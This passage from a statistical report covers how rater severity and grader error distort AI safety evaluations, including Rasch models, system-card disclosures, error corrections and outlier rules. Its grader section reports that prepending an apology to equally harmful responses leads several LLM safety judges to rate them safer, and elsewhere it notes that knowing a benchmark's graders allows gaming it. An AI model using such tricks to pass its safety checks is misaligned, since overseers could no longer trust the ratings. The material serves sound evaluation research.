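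Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who build evaluation datasets consider collecting more ratings per item. Their results support this most strongly for measures that use the full spread of ratings. In a dataset of social media comments, where different raters judged each batch of 20, detecting a significant difference in accuracy took the fewest ratings when each comment was rated only once. The dataset had 17,280 raters, so collecting more comments also brought in more raters. But the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the batches.

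### Many-facet Rasch modelling

Subtracting averages works when raters judge similar sets of responses. When the sets differ in difficulty and overlap only sparsely, evaluators need a model that estimates rater severity, response difficulty and system performance together. People who run medical exams have long faced this problem, and they call strict examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves".

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus et al., 2006) studied the clinical examination for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the UK. The data were 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. Each candidate performed seven tasks, such as taking a patient's history or examining the heart. Two examiners watched each task and independently marked it as a clear fail, fail, pass or clear pass, worth 1 to 4 points.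 Candidates needed 41 of the 56 points to pass.

Comparing the examiners' average marks would have made some of them look strict only because they saw weaker candidates. The British examiners who travelled to centres outside the UK were the most experienced, and candidates at those centres often had a lower pass rate.

The model that McManus and colleagues used instead starts from the odds of success. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

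logit(P) = ln[P ÷ (1 − P)]

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. In the basic model, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, a candidate's chance of success depends only on the candidate's ability, C, and the difficulty of the task, T:

logit(P) = C − T

A candidate whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. This is enough for questions with right and wrong answers. For a scale with several marks, the model adds a threshold, M, for each step up the scale, because moving from a fail to a pass may take more or less than moving from a pass to a clear pass. The "many-facet" version then adds the examiner's severity, E:

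logit(P) = C − T − M − E

P is now the probability that the candidate gets the higher of two neighbouring marks, given that they get one of the two. Suppose the candidate's ability, the task's difficulty and the threshold between fail and pass are all 0. An examiner of average severity, also 0, is as likely to pass the candidate as to fail them. The chance of a pass falls to 42% with an examiner whose severity is 0.33, and to 34% with one whose severity is 0.66.

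A computer program then searches for the abilities, difficulties, thresholds and severities that make the actual marks most probable. The program can identify the severities because two examiners watched each performance. Whatever made the candidate do well or badly was the same for both, so a consistent difference between their marks must come from the examiners.

The program can put all the examiners on one scale only if chains of shared candidates connect them. When McManus and colleagues used only two consecutive rounds of the examination, the data split into 19 unconnected groups. All three sets of three rounds they tried were connected, because enough examiners had worked with different colleagues in different rounds. The data were again unconnected when they used the marks from only one task. A safety evaluation with far fewer raters could easily have the same problem, so an evaluator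 should check for it before trusting any estimate of severity.

In the full data, the standard deviation was 0.87 logits for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for tasks. Squaring these figures gives the variances, so candidates accounted for about 87% of the systematic variance, examiners for 12% and tasks for 1%. Examiners' severities followed a roughly normal distribution, with most near the middle, so "hawk" and "dove" describe the ends of a range, not two types of examiner. The gap between the strictest and most lenient examiners was similar to the gap between the thresholds for a pass and a fail.

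Adjusting each candidate's mark for the severity of their examiners would have left 95.9% of results unchanged. About 2.6% of candidates would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. The overall pass rate would have risen from 46.6% to 47.6%.

The adjustment made so little difference partly because each candidate met ten examiners. If individual examiners' severities have a standard deviation of 0.33 logits, the average severity of ten randomly chosen examiners has a standard deviation of only about 0.10. The small effect in this examination therefore doesn't show that severity can be ignored in a safety evaluation where one or two people judge each system.

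Estimates for individual examiners were also imprecise. After 50 candidates, the standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 logits, more than half the standard deviation among all examiners. It fell to 0.13 after 100 candidates and 0.07 after 400. When McManus and colleagues estimated severity separately for earlier and later rounds, the two estimates correlated at 0.60 among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, but at only 0.13 among those who had seen the fewest. An evaluator who adjusts for a rater's severity after a few dozen judgments may be correcting mostly for chance.

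In a safety evaluation, systems take the place of candidates, and prompts take the place of tasks. If raters only mark responses as safe or unsafe, the model can be as simple as this:

logit(probability of a flag) = how bad the response is + the rater's severity

When severity is measured in logits, the same difference between raters changes the chance of a flag by different amounts for different responses. If a typical rater has a 6% chance of flagging a certain response, a rater who is 1.37 logits stricter has a 20% chance. The same difference raises the chance from 50% to 80% for a borderline response, but only from 0.5% to about 2% for a plainly harmless one. Subtracting 14 percentage points from the failure rate a strict rater reports for every system would therefore overcorrect for very safe systems.

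An important limitation of the model is that it gives each examiner one severity for all candidates and tasks. The software could not estimate whether some examiners were strict only on certain tasks or with certain candidates, and McManus and colleagues warn that their variance shares may be inaccurate as a result. Such patterns are likely in AI evaluation, where a chemist may be strict about chemistry and relaxed about everything else. A single severity for all eight criteria would also have hidden one psychiatrist's strict reading of the criterion about a chatbot's limits.

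McManus and colleagues recommend that examiners not try to correct their own severity. A statistical model can remove a bias that stays constant, but an examiner who has just learned that they are severe may become more lenient by an unknown amount. Calibration sessions, in which raters discuss their differences and agree on a common reading of the rubric, can also change raters' severity by an unknown amount. They are still worthwhile, because it is better to correct a misreading of the rubric than to model it, but they should take place before the main ratings begin. If one happens halfway through, the evaluator should treat each rater's earlier and later ratings as if they came from two different people.

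The other approach is to pair a strict examiner with a lenient one and leave the raw marks unadjusted, which makes the result easier to explain to a candidate who has failed. McManus and colleagues were unsure whether this would be practical in a real examination. It should be easier in an AI evaluation because the evaluator can send any response to any rater, but the evaluator must first estimate each rater's severity on a shared set of responses.

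### Automated graders as raters

The same models can include an automated grader as another rater. Zhang and Esposito point out that a new version of the grader should count as a new rater, since the update may have changed its severity. If an evaluator switches to a newer grader and a newer system in the same month without re-scoring any old responses, a change in the failure rate could come from either.

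Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a model designed for this purpose at the UK AI Security Institute. For a rubric with scores from 1 to 10, it assumes an underlying continuous score:

underlying score = overall average + grader's effect + system's effect + effect of this grader on this system

Cutpoints, which work like the thresholds in the Rasch model, divide this continuous score into the ten marks. A positive grader effect means the grader is generous, so the effect is severity with the sign reversed. The last term allows for a grader favouring responses from its own model family, which a constant severity can't capture.

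The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, along with their probabilities. It can also treat human and automated graders as two groups. Each grader's estimate is then pulled towards the average of its group, most strongly for graders with few ratings. As a result, a few unusual judgments are less likely to make a grader seem extreme.

In one example from Dubois and colleagues, human and automated graders score answers to four questions. Two systems answer each question 25 times, and every grader scores every answer. The model shows that the humans consistently give higher scores than the automated graders, but that all of them largely agree about which questions were answered well. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which would usually be taken to mean that the scores are worthless. It is much higher when Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's effect,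 simulate the scores again and recalculate it. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in severity rather than inconsistent judgment.

The data in this example are simulated, so the example shows that the method can find such a pattern but not how common the pattern is among real graders. The higher alpha describes hypothetical graders who all have the same severity. Real graders would still disagree about how many responses fall above a cut-off, so an evaluator who reports the higher alpha should also report the original alpha.

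Repeated runs of an automated grader share the same severity, so they can't substitute for different raters. If the variances from the earlier example applied to automated graders, a single grader judging 1,000 responses would leave a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Taking the most common of five answers from that grader would barely reduce this error. Using several different graders would help more, if they don't all make the same mistakes.

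Repeating a judgment tests only whether the grader is consistent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, compared this consistency with accuracy for 11 language models. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and child sexual abuse. For each pair, the models and three human annotators chose the safer response or declared a tie. When the models judged the pairs again with their randomness setting at zero, between 0% and 5.7% of their verdicts changed. But they agreed with the majority of the human annotators only 62% to 71% of the time.

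Some of that disagreement may come from the set-up, since the humans had special training and a detailed rubric with many examples, while the models had much less guidance. In a second test, which did not depend on human judgment, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with a copy that began with an apology for being unable to answer and then answered anyway. The two were equally harmful, so the right verdict was a tie. The table gives the results for six of the models. A net preference of 100% would mean that the model always called the apologetic copy safer, and a negative figure means that it tended to choose the original.

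| Grader | Verdicts that changed on a repeat run | Net preference for the apologetic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7b | 0.0% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 46% |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2% |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 83% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 97% |

Mistral 8x7b gave the same verdicts every time, yet apologies often misled it, while Command R Plus changed a few verdicts and was rarely misled. These are old models, and current graders may well handle apologies better, but perfect repeatability would not be evidence that they do.

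Adjusting for severity would not correct this kind of error, because the grader's severity depends on what it is judging. A grader biased towards apologies is lenient towards systems that apologise and normal towards the rest. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared two systems after adding the apology to all of one system's responses. That system's win rate changed by 15 percentage points with the most susceptible grader. The order of the two responses had an even larger effect, of up to 29 points.

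They also tried panels of three to five models that voted. The best panel had only three members, chosen partly because two of them had opposite preferences about response order. It was harder to mislead than most individual graders, but apologies and response order still affected its judgments. Choosing the members required testing each model for these errors beforehand, and a repeatability check would not have revealed them.

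### What an adjustment assumes

All these models estimate differences between raters, but they can't show which rater is right. Zhang and Esposito put every score on reviewer A's scale because A had worked on every batch, and they note that they cannot say whether A or B was correct. Dubois and colleagues measure each grader against the average of the graders. Either reference point works for comparing systems or following a trend, since it affects both sides of the comparison.

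A release limit is different because it applies to the absolute failure rate. In the hypothetical panel of ten raters, the tenth flagged 20 responses and the other nine flagged 6 on average. If the evaluator measures severity relative to those nine, the tenth is 14 points too strict, and subtracting 14 brings the panel's failure rate to 6.0%, the same as excluding the tenth rater. If severity is measured relative to all ten, the adjustments cancel out and the rate stays at 7.4%. With a limit of 7%, the system passes using the first reference point and fails using the second, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either.

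Adjusting the tenth rater's ratings to the level of the others also assumes that the extra strictness is error. If the 14 disputed responses really are dangerous, the adjustment changes a correct figure of 20% to 6%.

McManus and colleagues mention a suggestion that lenient examiners are thinking of the candidate, while strict ones are thinking of the patients the candidate will go on to treat. Examiners who had seen more candidates were slightly stricter, with a correlation of 0.08. Experience may have taught them to notice faults, or strict people may volunteer to examine more often, and it is impossible to tell which from the marks. Adjusting the marks is meant to remove all of this severity, whatever the reason for it.

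Severity can also vary with raters' backgrounds. In the 104-rater version of DICES, Asian raters judged 39.1% of the conversations unsafe on average, and White raters judged 28.7% unsafe. These groups had only 21 and 25 people, so the gap among raters in general could be much smaller or larger. Part of the gap may come from differences in how people use a rating scale, and part from one group recognising some harms more readily than the other. Adjusting all raters to a common level of severity would remove both parts.

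An evaluator can test the assumption that a strict rater's extra flags are errors by checking them on responses whose true status is known by other means, such as malicious code that someone has run. If most of the extra flags on these responses are wrong, it is reasonable to treat the strictness as error, at least for that kind of response. Evaluators can use the same kind of check to correct a failure rate for a grader's errors.

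The pattern of flags may also show that severity is the wrong explanation. A rater who was merely stricter than the others would flag nearly everything they flagged, plus some borderline responses. But the tenth rater passed responses that received at least four of the other nine raters' 54 flags, since the six responses that this rater and most of the others flagged can account for at most 50. The tenth rater's 14 extra flags were for responses that nobody else thought unsafe. This rater was either looking for something different or careless, and a single number for severity can't describe either.

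## What AI evaluation reports disclose about their raters

To adjust a published failure rate for severity, or to see how much it depends on one or two raters, a reader needs to know how many raters there were, which responses they shared and how often they agreed. If developers publish these details, they do so in system cards. The table covers two cards from Anthropic, one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and one for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The last row covers a chatbot safety benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues describe in *AILUMINATE* (2025). "Not stated" means that the published description of the evaluation omits the detail.

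| Evaluation | Raters | Overlap | Agreement | What the margin of error covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, harmful requests | Automated grader, model not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Opus 4, bioweapon planning trial | Deloitte, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Opus 4, bioweapons questions | Outside experts, number not stated | Not stated | "Low" reliability, no coefficient | Not stated |
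| Mythos 5.1, expert red-teaming | Specialists, including three in chemistry | Each expert rated their own scenarios | Individual ratings, no coefficient | No margin given |
| Mythos 5.1, team exercise | Independent experts, number not stated | Same graders for every team | Not stated | No margin given |
| AILuminate | Automated graders, trained on labels from people | Three people per labelled response | No coefficient | Errors of the automated graders |

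Neither Anthropic nor Ghosh and colleagues say whether they excluded any raters from these evaluations. They don't describe blinding either, but graders in the team exercise presumably didn't know which teams were specialists, since Anthropic reports that the graders couldn't reliably tell.

Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results on weapons confidential and shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Secrecy doesn't explain why the number of graders and a coefficient for their agreement are missing, because neither would help anyone plan an attack. Published details of grading can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a grading change to a capability test called BenchCAD that was not yet in the runs behind the published scores.

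### The Claude Opus 4 planning trial

In the trial where Deloitte graded plans to acquire a bioweapon, each group had 8 to 10 participants. Participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25% ± 13%, compared with 63% ± 13% for those who also had Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for those who had Sonnet 4. Anthropic calculates "uplift" by dividing the average score with Claude by the average without it, which gives 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

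Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that one of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out a need for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

Anthropic does not say whether the plus-or-minus figures are the standard deviation of the participants' scores, a 95% margin of error for the group's average, or the standard error of that average. The difference matters because uplift is calculated by dividing by the control group's score, which is low and uncertain. The table gives an approximate 95% range for uplift under each reading. It assumes nine participants per group and uses Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for the ratio of two averages.

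| If the ± figure is | Uplift, Opus 4 | Uplift, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 95% margin for the average | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Standard error of the average | 1.0 upwards, no upper limit | 0.6 upwards, no upper limit |

The range for Opus 4 extends past 2.8 whatever the figures mean, so the company was right to be cautious. For Sonnet 4 the meaning matters. If the figures are standard deviations, the whole range is below 2.8. If they are 95% margins, it goes well beyond 2.8, and the trial alone could not support the decision to use weaker safeguards. (Anthropic did have other evidence, including sessions in which Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.)

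These ranges also leave out part of the uncertainty from grading. A grader's random errors add to the spread of scores, but strictness that applies equally to every plan does not. Such strictness would change the ratio between the two groups' averages but not the difference, which was 38 points for Opus 4. If Deloitte had marked every plan five points lower, the averages would have been 58% and 20%, and the uplift 2.9. If it had marked every plan five points higher, the uplift would have been 2.3. Slightly stricter graders could therefore have put Opus 4 over the company's limit with the same plans.

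Blinding also matters because graders may have marked the plans that participants wrote with Claude more generously or more harshly if they could recognise them, for example by their style. That would bias the difference as well as the ratio.

Deloitte updated its rubric after the earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53 for that model under the updated rubric. Readers can compare this figure with those for the newer models without wondering whether the rubric change caused any difference.

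Anthropic is more open about another test in the same card, whose scoring reliability it considers low "due to human grading", though it gives no coefficient. Outside experts marked the models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and the company compared the results with people's answers from an experiment in summer 2024. Opus 4 did better than people with relevant doctorates on 17 questions, below the threshold for concern of 27.

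Random errors are unlikely to account for a gap of ten questions, so low reliability probably doesn't invalidate the conclusion that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But it does make the drop from 18 questions for earlier Claude models to 17 meaningless. A difference in severity could matter more, because if the people who marked the models' answers were stricter than those who had marked the human ones, all 33 comparisons would be biased in the same direction. Anthropic does not state whether the same people marked both sets.

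### Expert judgment of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic still relied partly on expert raters to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. Its reasons included the model's poor strategic judgment, few new ideas and mistakes that take expertise to catch, all of which came up when experts worked with the model. Automated tests also contributed to the decision.

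The experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to getting rare insights from a world-leading one. Biology experts gave a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third expert gave it a 0.

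If the other two experts both gave a 3, the average for chemistry is 2 with the third expert's score and 3 without it. Anthropic reports the individual score of 0 but gives no reason for it. The third expert may be a harsh rater, or may have caught errors that the other two missed. Anthropic notes that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its mistakes. The model may also have refused to help, since Anthropic found that even the version without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks.

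Each expert rated only their own scenarios, so the ratings can't show whether the third chemist was stricter or had received worse help. Asking each chemist to also rate the other two chemists' conversations with the model would have shown which was true and taken only a few more ratings.

The 0 matters less to the decision than it might seem, because Anthropic emphasises that no expert has yet scored a model as equal to a world-leading expert, and one low score can't change that. But a larger panel is more likely to include someone who would give a 4. If the chemists were a random sample of suitable experts, three ratings without a 4 would be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 63% of such experts giving one. This limit would fall to 26% with ten such ratings and to about 10% with 30. An expert who is not among the world's best may also fail to recognise an insight that deserves a 4.

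The comparison with the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, is better evidence. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or lower than Mythos 5. Each expert's severity largely cancels out because the same person rated both models. This comparison can't show whether Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold, so any error in that earlier judgment also affects the judgment of Mythos 5.1.

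In the team exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model specialist to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The pathologists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the pathologists' teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, conclude that generalists with the model's help largely overcame their lack of expertise.

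Unreliable grading would produce the same result. Graders who disagree about what makes a good plan can't separate specialists from generalists, even if the plans differ a great deal. An agreement coefficient would help decide between the two explanations, although with five teams it would be very imprecise. Here low reliability would make the model look more dangerous than it is, because the exercise measures how well the model substitutes for expertise.

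### Grader error in AILuminate

AILuminate tests a chatbot on 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, and several language models together classify each response as safe or unsafe. To train some of these models, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample responses. Three people labelled each response and the majority decided, so a response that only one person flagged counted as safe. MLCommons also asked psychiatrists at Stanford to annotate responses about suicide and self-harm, because they may recognise unacceptable responses that an average annotator would miss.

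Ghosh and colleagues found that grader error was the largest source of error they had observed in the scores. The choice of prompts and the randomness of a chatbot's responses also contribute and may be substantial. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe responses that the graders pass, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of safe responses that they flag. MLCommons designed its graders to keep the false-safe rate low, which made the false-unsafe rate high, so the benchmark probably overstates how often chatbots fail.

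Ghosh and colleagues use the false-safe rate to calculate an upper bound for each score and the false-unsafe rate to calculate a lower bound. The resulting band can span more than one of the benchmark's five grades, from Poor to Excellent. It is more useful than a margin based only on the number of prompts, because it includes the error they consider largest. But it measures how far the graders differ from the human labels, which may also be wrong.

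The paper's appendix lists ways a benchmark can fail and the safeguards MLCommons has adopted. One safeguard marked as adopted is that graders reliably have a low rate of rejecting acceptable responses, which contradicts the high false-unsafe rate in the main text. Another is that MLCommons measures agreement between human raters and improves its methods until agreement is high, but the entry gives no agreement coefficient. The paper's stated limitations include a need for clearer instructions to annotators and more ratings per response.

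### Correcting a failure rate for grader error

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the failure rate itself. The responses that a grader flags consist of the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-unsafe rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − false-safe rate − false-unsafe rate)

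Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table applies it to an observed failure rate of 5%, with hypothetical error rates.

| False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% |

If the grader misses 25% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, it overstates the failure rate. Out of 1,000 responses, about 41 are unsafe, and the grader flags 31 of them. It also flags 19 of the 959 safe responses, for a total of about 50. When failures are rare, most responses are safe, so changing the false-unsafe rate by one percentage point changes the result considerably.

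AILuminate's bounds seem to correct for only one kind of error at a time. With the same error rates, that approach would give 3.1% and 6.7%. These figures are useful as outer limits, but an evaluator who has estimates of both error rates should also report the combined correction.

The grader's error rates are uncertain. If experts check 200 safe responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged four, the estimated false-unsafe rate is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With a false-safe rate of 25%, the corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 6%.

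The false-safe rate is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to find failures that the grader passed. In the example, only about 10 of the 950 passed responses are unsafe, so checking 200 of them would turn up about two unsafe ones. Evaluators can instead test the grader on a collection of known failures, but the result applies to a new system only if that system's failures are about as easy to spot as those in the collection. One way a benchmark can fail, according to Ghosh and colleagues, is that graders may make more errors on some systems than on others.

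The formula also shows that grader error can change a reported rate by more than the margin published in a system card. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, with a margin of 0.30 percentage points, so its automated grader counted 1.57% of responses as harmful. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses and missed no harmful ones, the true rate would be about 0.6%, a correction more than three times the published margin.

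Comparing systems removes only some of this error. AILuminate bases most of its grades on a chatbot's failure rate divided by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that bias in the graders affects these grades much less because it applies to both systems. But false flags add a similar number of percentage points to each rate, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference system has a true failure rate of 4% and the error rates are again 25% and 2%.

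| True failure rate | True ratio | Deserved grade | Observed ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | Very Good | 0.55 | Good |
| 16% | 4.0 | Poor | 2.8 | Fair |

These errors therefore make safe chatbots look worse than they are and unsafe ones look better. The top grade, Excellent, is based on the absolute rate of unsafe responses, which must be at most 0.1%. With a false-unsafe rate of 2%, a chatbot that never gave an unsafe response could not get that grade.

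### Reporting standards

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, evaluators often fail to make clear whether an accuracy figure describes how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark or how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The second needs a wider interval, because other questions would have given a different result. Some of the 22 language models in the guidance may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on all questions of that kind.

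The guidance recommends a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This may be enough for multiple-choice tests. When people or language models judge the answers, the evaluator can add a term for each rater, as the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian model does. The principle that evaluators should define what their interval covers also applies to raters. For example, a developer could state that its interval allows for new prompts but not for new raters.

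NIST is also drafting guidance for running automated tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the draft's practices are voluntary and that the last of its three stages covers analysis and reporting.

The most specific requirements for raters come from outside government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. A developer's report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it meets in full and half a point for each it meets only at a minimum level. The table lists the criteria on grading.

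| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number, recruitment and any training |
| Human grading process | Content of the rubric and instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A coefficient, or a reason for not giving one |
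| Automated grader | The underlying model | Any modifications |
| Automated grading process | Rubric and instructions | A sample prompt, and how repeated grades were combined |
| Check on the automated grader | Whether the evaluator compared it with experts or another grader | A coefficient, and whether the check covered all items or some |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for tests like the 33 questions about biological weapons in the Opus 4 card. On a strict reading, Anthropic's description earns half a point out of three for human grading. Anthropic calls the graders "external experts" without giving their qualifications or affiliation. It mentions rubrics for each question but not whether grading was blind. It does state that reliability was low, which meets the minimum for reporting agreement, since credit depends on disclosure whether or not the result is good.

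McCaslin and colleagues did not write this version for red-teaming or for trials such as the one Deloitte graded, although they expect many of the criteria to matter there too. They cite the Opus 4 trial as a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders can't scrutinise its methods. By the same criteria, the trial would at best meet the minimum for describing its graders, because Anthropic names Deloitte but gives neither the number of graders nor any measure of their agreement. The Mythos 5.1 card includes the full scoring scale and individual experts' ratings, so readers can at least see how much the experts disagreed.

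MLCommons keeps its automated graders' identities secret because a developer who knew them could use the same models to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. MLCommons could publish agreement coefficients and error rates without naming the graders.

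The standard is weaker on exclusions. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to explain how they handled questions with ambiguous answers. Their sample text for human grading describes three graders who marked each answer independently and disagreed on 23% of the questions. The graders discussed each of these for 15 minutes and excluded the 7% of responses on which they still disagreed.

Dropping 7% of responses can change a conclusion. If 7 of 100 answers are dropped and 55 of the other 93 are correct, the score is 59%, just under the 60% threshold used in another of the standard's examples to rule out a dangerous capability. If the seven disputed answers were kept and counted as correct, the score would be 62%. The standard also doesn't specify whether to calculate the agreement coefficient before or after such a discussion, and it will be much higher afterward.

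McCaslin and colleagues do not ask evaluators to report whether they excluded any raters. A developer could remove one of four raters, describe the other three, publish the coefficient for those three and still receive full credit.

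## Identifying extreme raters and finding out why they differ

A common rule treats raters as extreme if they are more than three standard deviations from the average. In the hypothetical panel of ten, where nine raters flag between 4 and 8 responses and the tenth flags 20, this rule doesn't identify even the tenth rater as extreme.

### The limit on small panels

The ten raters flag 7.4 responses on average, with a standard deviation of 4.58. The tenth rater's score is:

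z = (20 − 7.4) ÷ 4.58 = 2.75

The tenth rater flags more than twice as many responses as anyone else but still has a score below 3, because the standard deviation includes that rater's own total. Without that total, the standard deviation would be only 1.225. If the tenth rater had flagged all 100 responses, the standard deviation would have risen to 29.7 and the score only to 2.84.

In a panel of n raters, no score can exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n. To see why, suppose one rater's total is d above the average. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the other n − 1 raters must be a combined d below it. Their squared deviations are smallest when each of them is the same distance below, d ÷ (n − 1), and these squares add up to d² ÷ (n − 1). The sum of all the squared deviations is therefore at least:

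d² + d² ÷ (n − 1) = d² × n ÷ (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of at least d × √n ÷ (n − 1). The score is d divided by the standard deviation, so it is at most (n − 1) ÷ √n.

According to Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993), a value can lie at most 1.79 standard deviations from the mean in a sample of five, 2.85 in a sample of ten and 3.02 in a sample of eleven. A three-standard-deviation rule therefore can't flag anyone in a panel of fewer than eleven raters, however extreme their ratings are, and even a two-standard-deviation rule can't flag anyone in a panel of five.

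### Rules that work better

One remedy is to keep the same score and lower the cut-off. Grubbs' test sets the cut-off according to the number of raters, using a formula in NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*. For ten raters, the cut-off is 2.29 at the 5% level, so the tenth rater's score of 2.75 counts as extreme. The test assumes that the other totals roughly follow a normal distribution.

Another remedy is to compare each rater only with the others. The other nine raters average 6 flags, with a standard deviation of 1.225, so the tenth rater's score is (20 − 6) ÷ 1.225, or 11.4. This score slightly exaggerates how unusual the rater is, because nine people give only a rough estimate of how much raters normally vary. Researchers who compare one patient with a few healthy people have the same problem. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person who experiences tastes when hearing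 words and sounds, uses a modified t-test that corrects for it. Here, that test lowers the score to 10.8. If the evaluator also corrects for having tested the most extreme of ten raters, the test always gives the same result as Grubbs' test.

Both remedies can fail when there are two extreme raters. Suppose the rater who flagged 8 responses had instead flagged 20, as the other extreme rater did. The standard deviation of all ten totals would rise to 6.08, and both extreme raters would score only 1.88. In this effect, called masking, each extreme value inflates the measured spread and makes the other look less extreme. Leaving out one of the two doesn't help much, because the other is still in the comparison group.

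Iglewicz and Hoaglin avoid masking by using medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. In the original panel, the median total is 6, and the raters' distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 14. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The tenth rater's score is 14 ÷ 1.483, or 9.4, far above the suggested cut-off of 3.5. The next most extreme raters, with 4 and 8 flags, score 1.3.

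| Rule | Cut-off | One rater with 20 flags | Two raters with 20 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations from the average | 3 | 2.75 | 1.88 |
| Grubbs' test | 2.29 | 2.75 | 1.88 |
| Standard deviations from the other raters | 3 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Median and scaled median absolute deviation | 3.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The median rule doesn't work if more than half the raters have the same total, because the median absolute deviation is zero and a rater with a single extra flag gets an infinite score. This can easily happen when failures are rare and most raters flag, say, two responses. An evaluator should therefore look at the totals as well as the scores.

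Any rule will also sometimes pick out ordinary raters. Boxplots, a common type of chart, mark points far outside the middle half of the data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the usual version marks at least one point in about 20% of samples of ten from a normal distribution, even though nothing is wrong with the data. They use such rules to find values to investigate, and want much stricter rules for discarding anything.

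All these calculations use totals, so they miss a rater who flags six responses that nobody else flags. An evaluator can find such raters by calculating each rater's average agreement with the others and applying the median rule to those averages.

### A three-sigma test in a published evaluation

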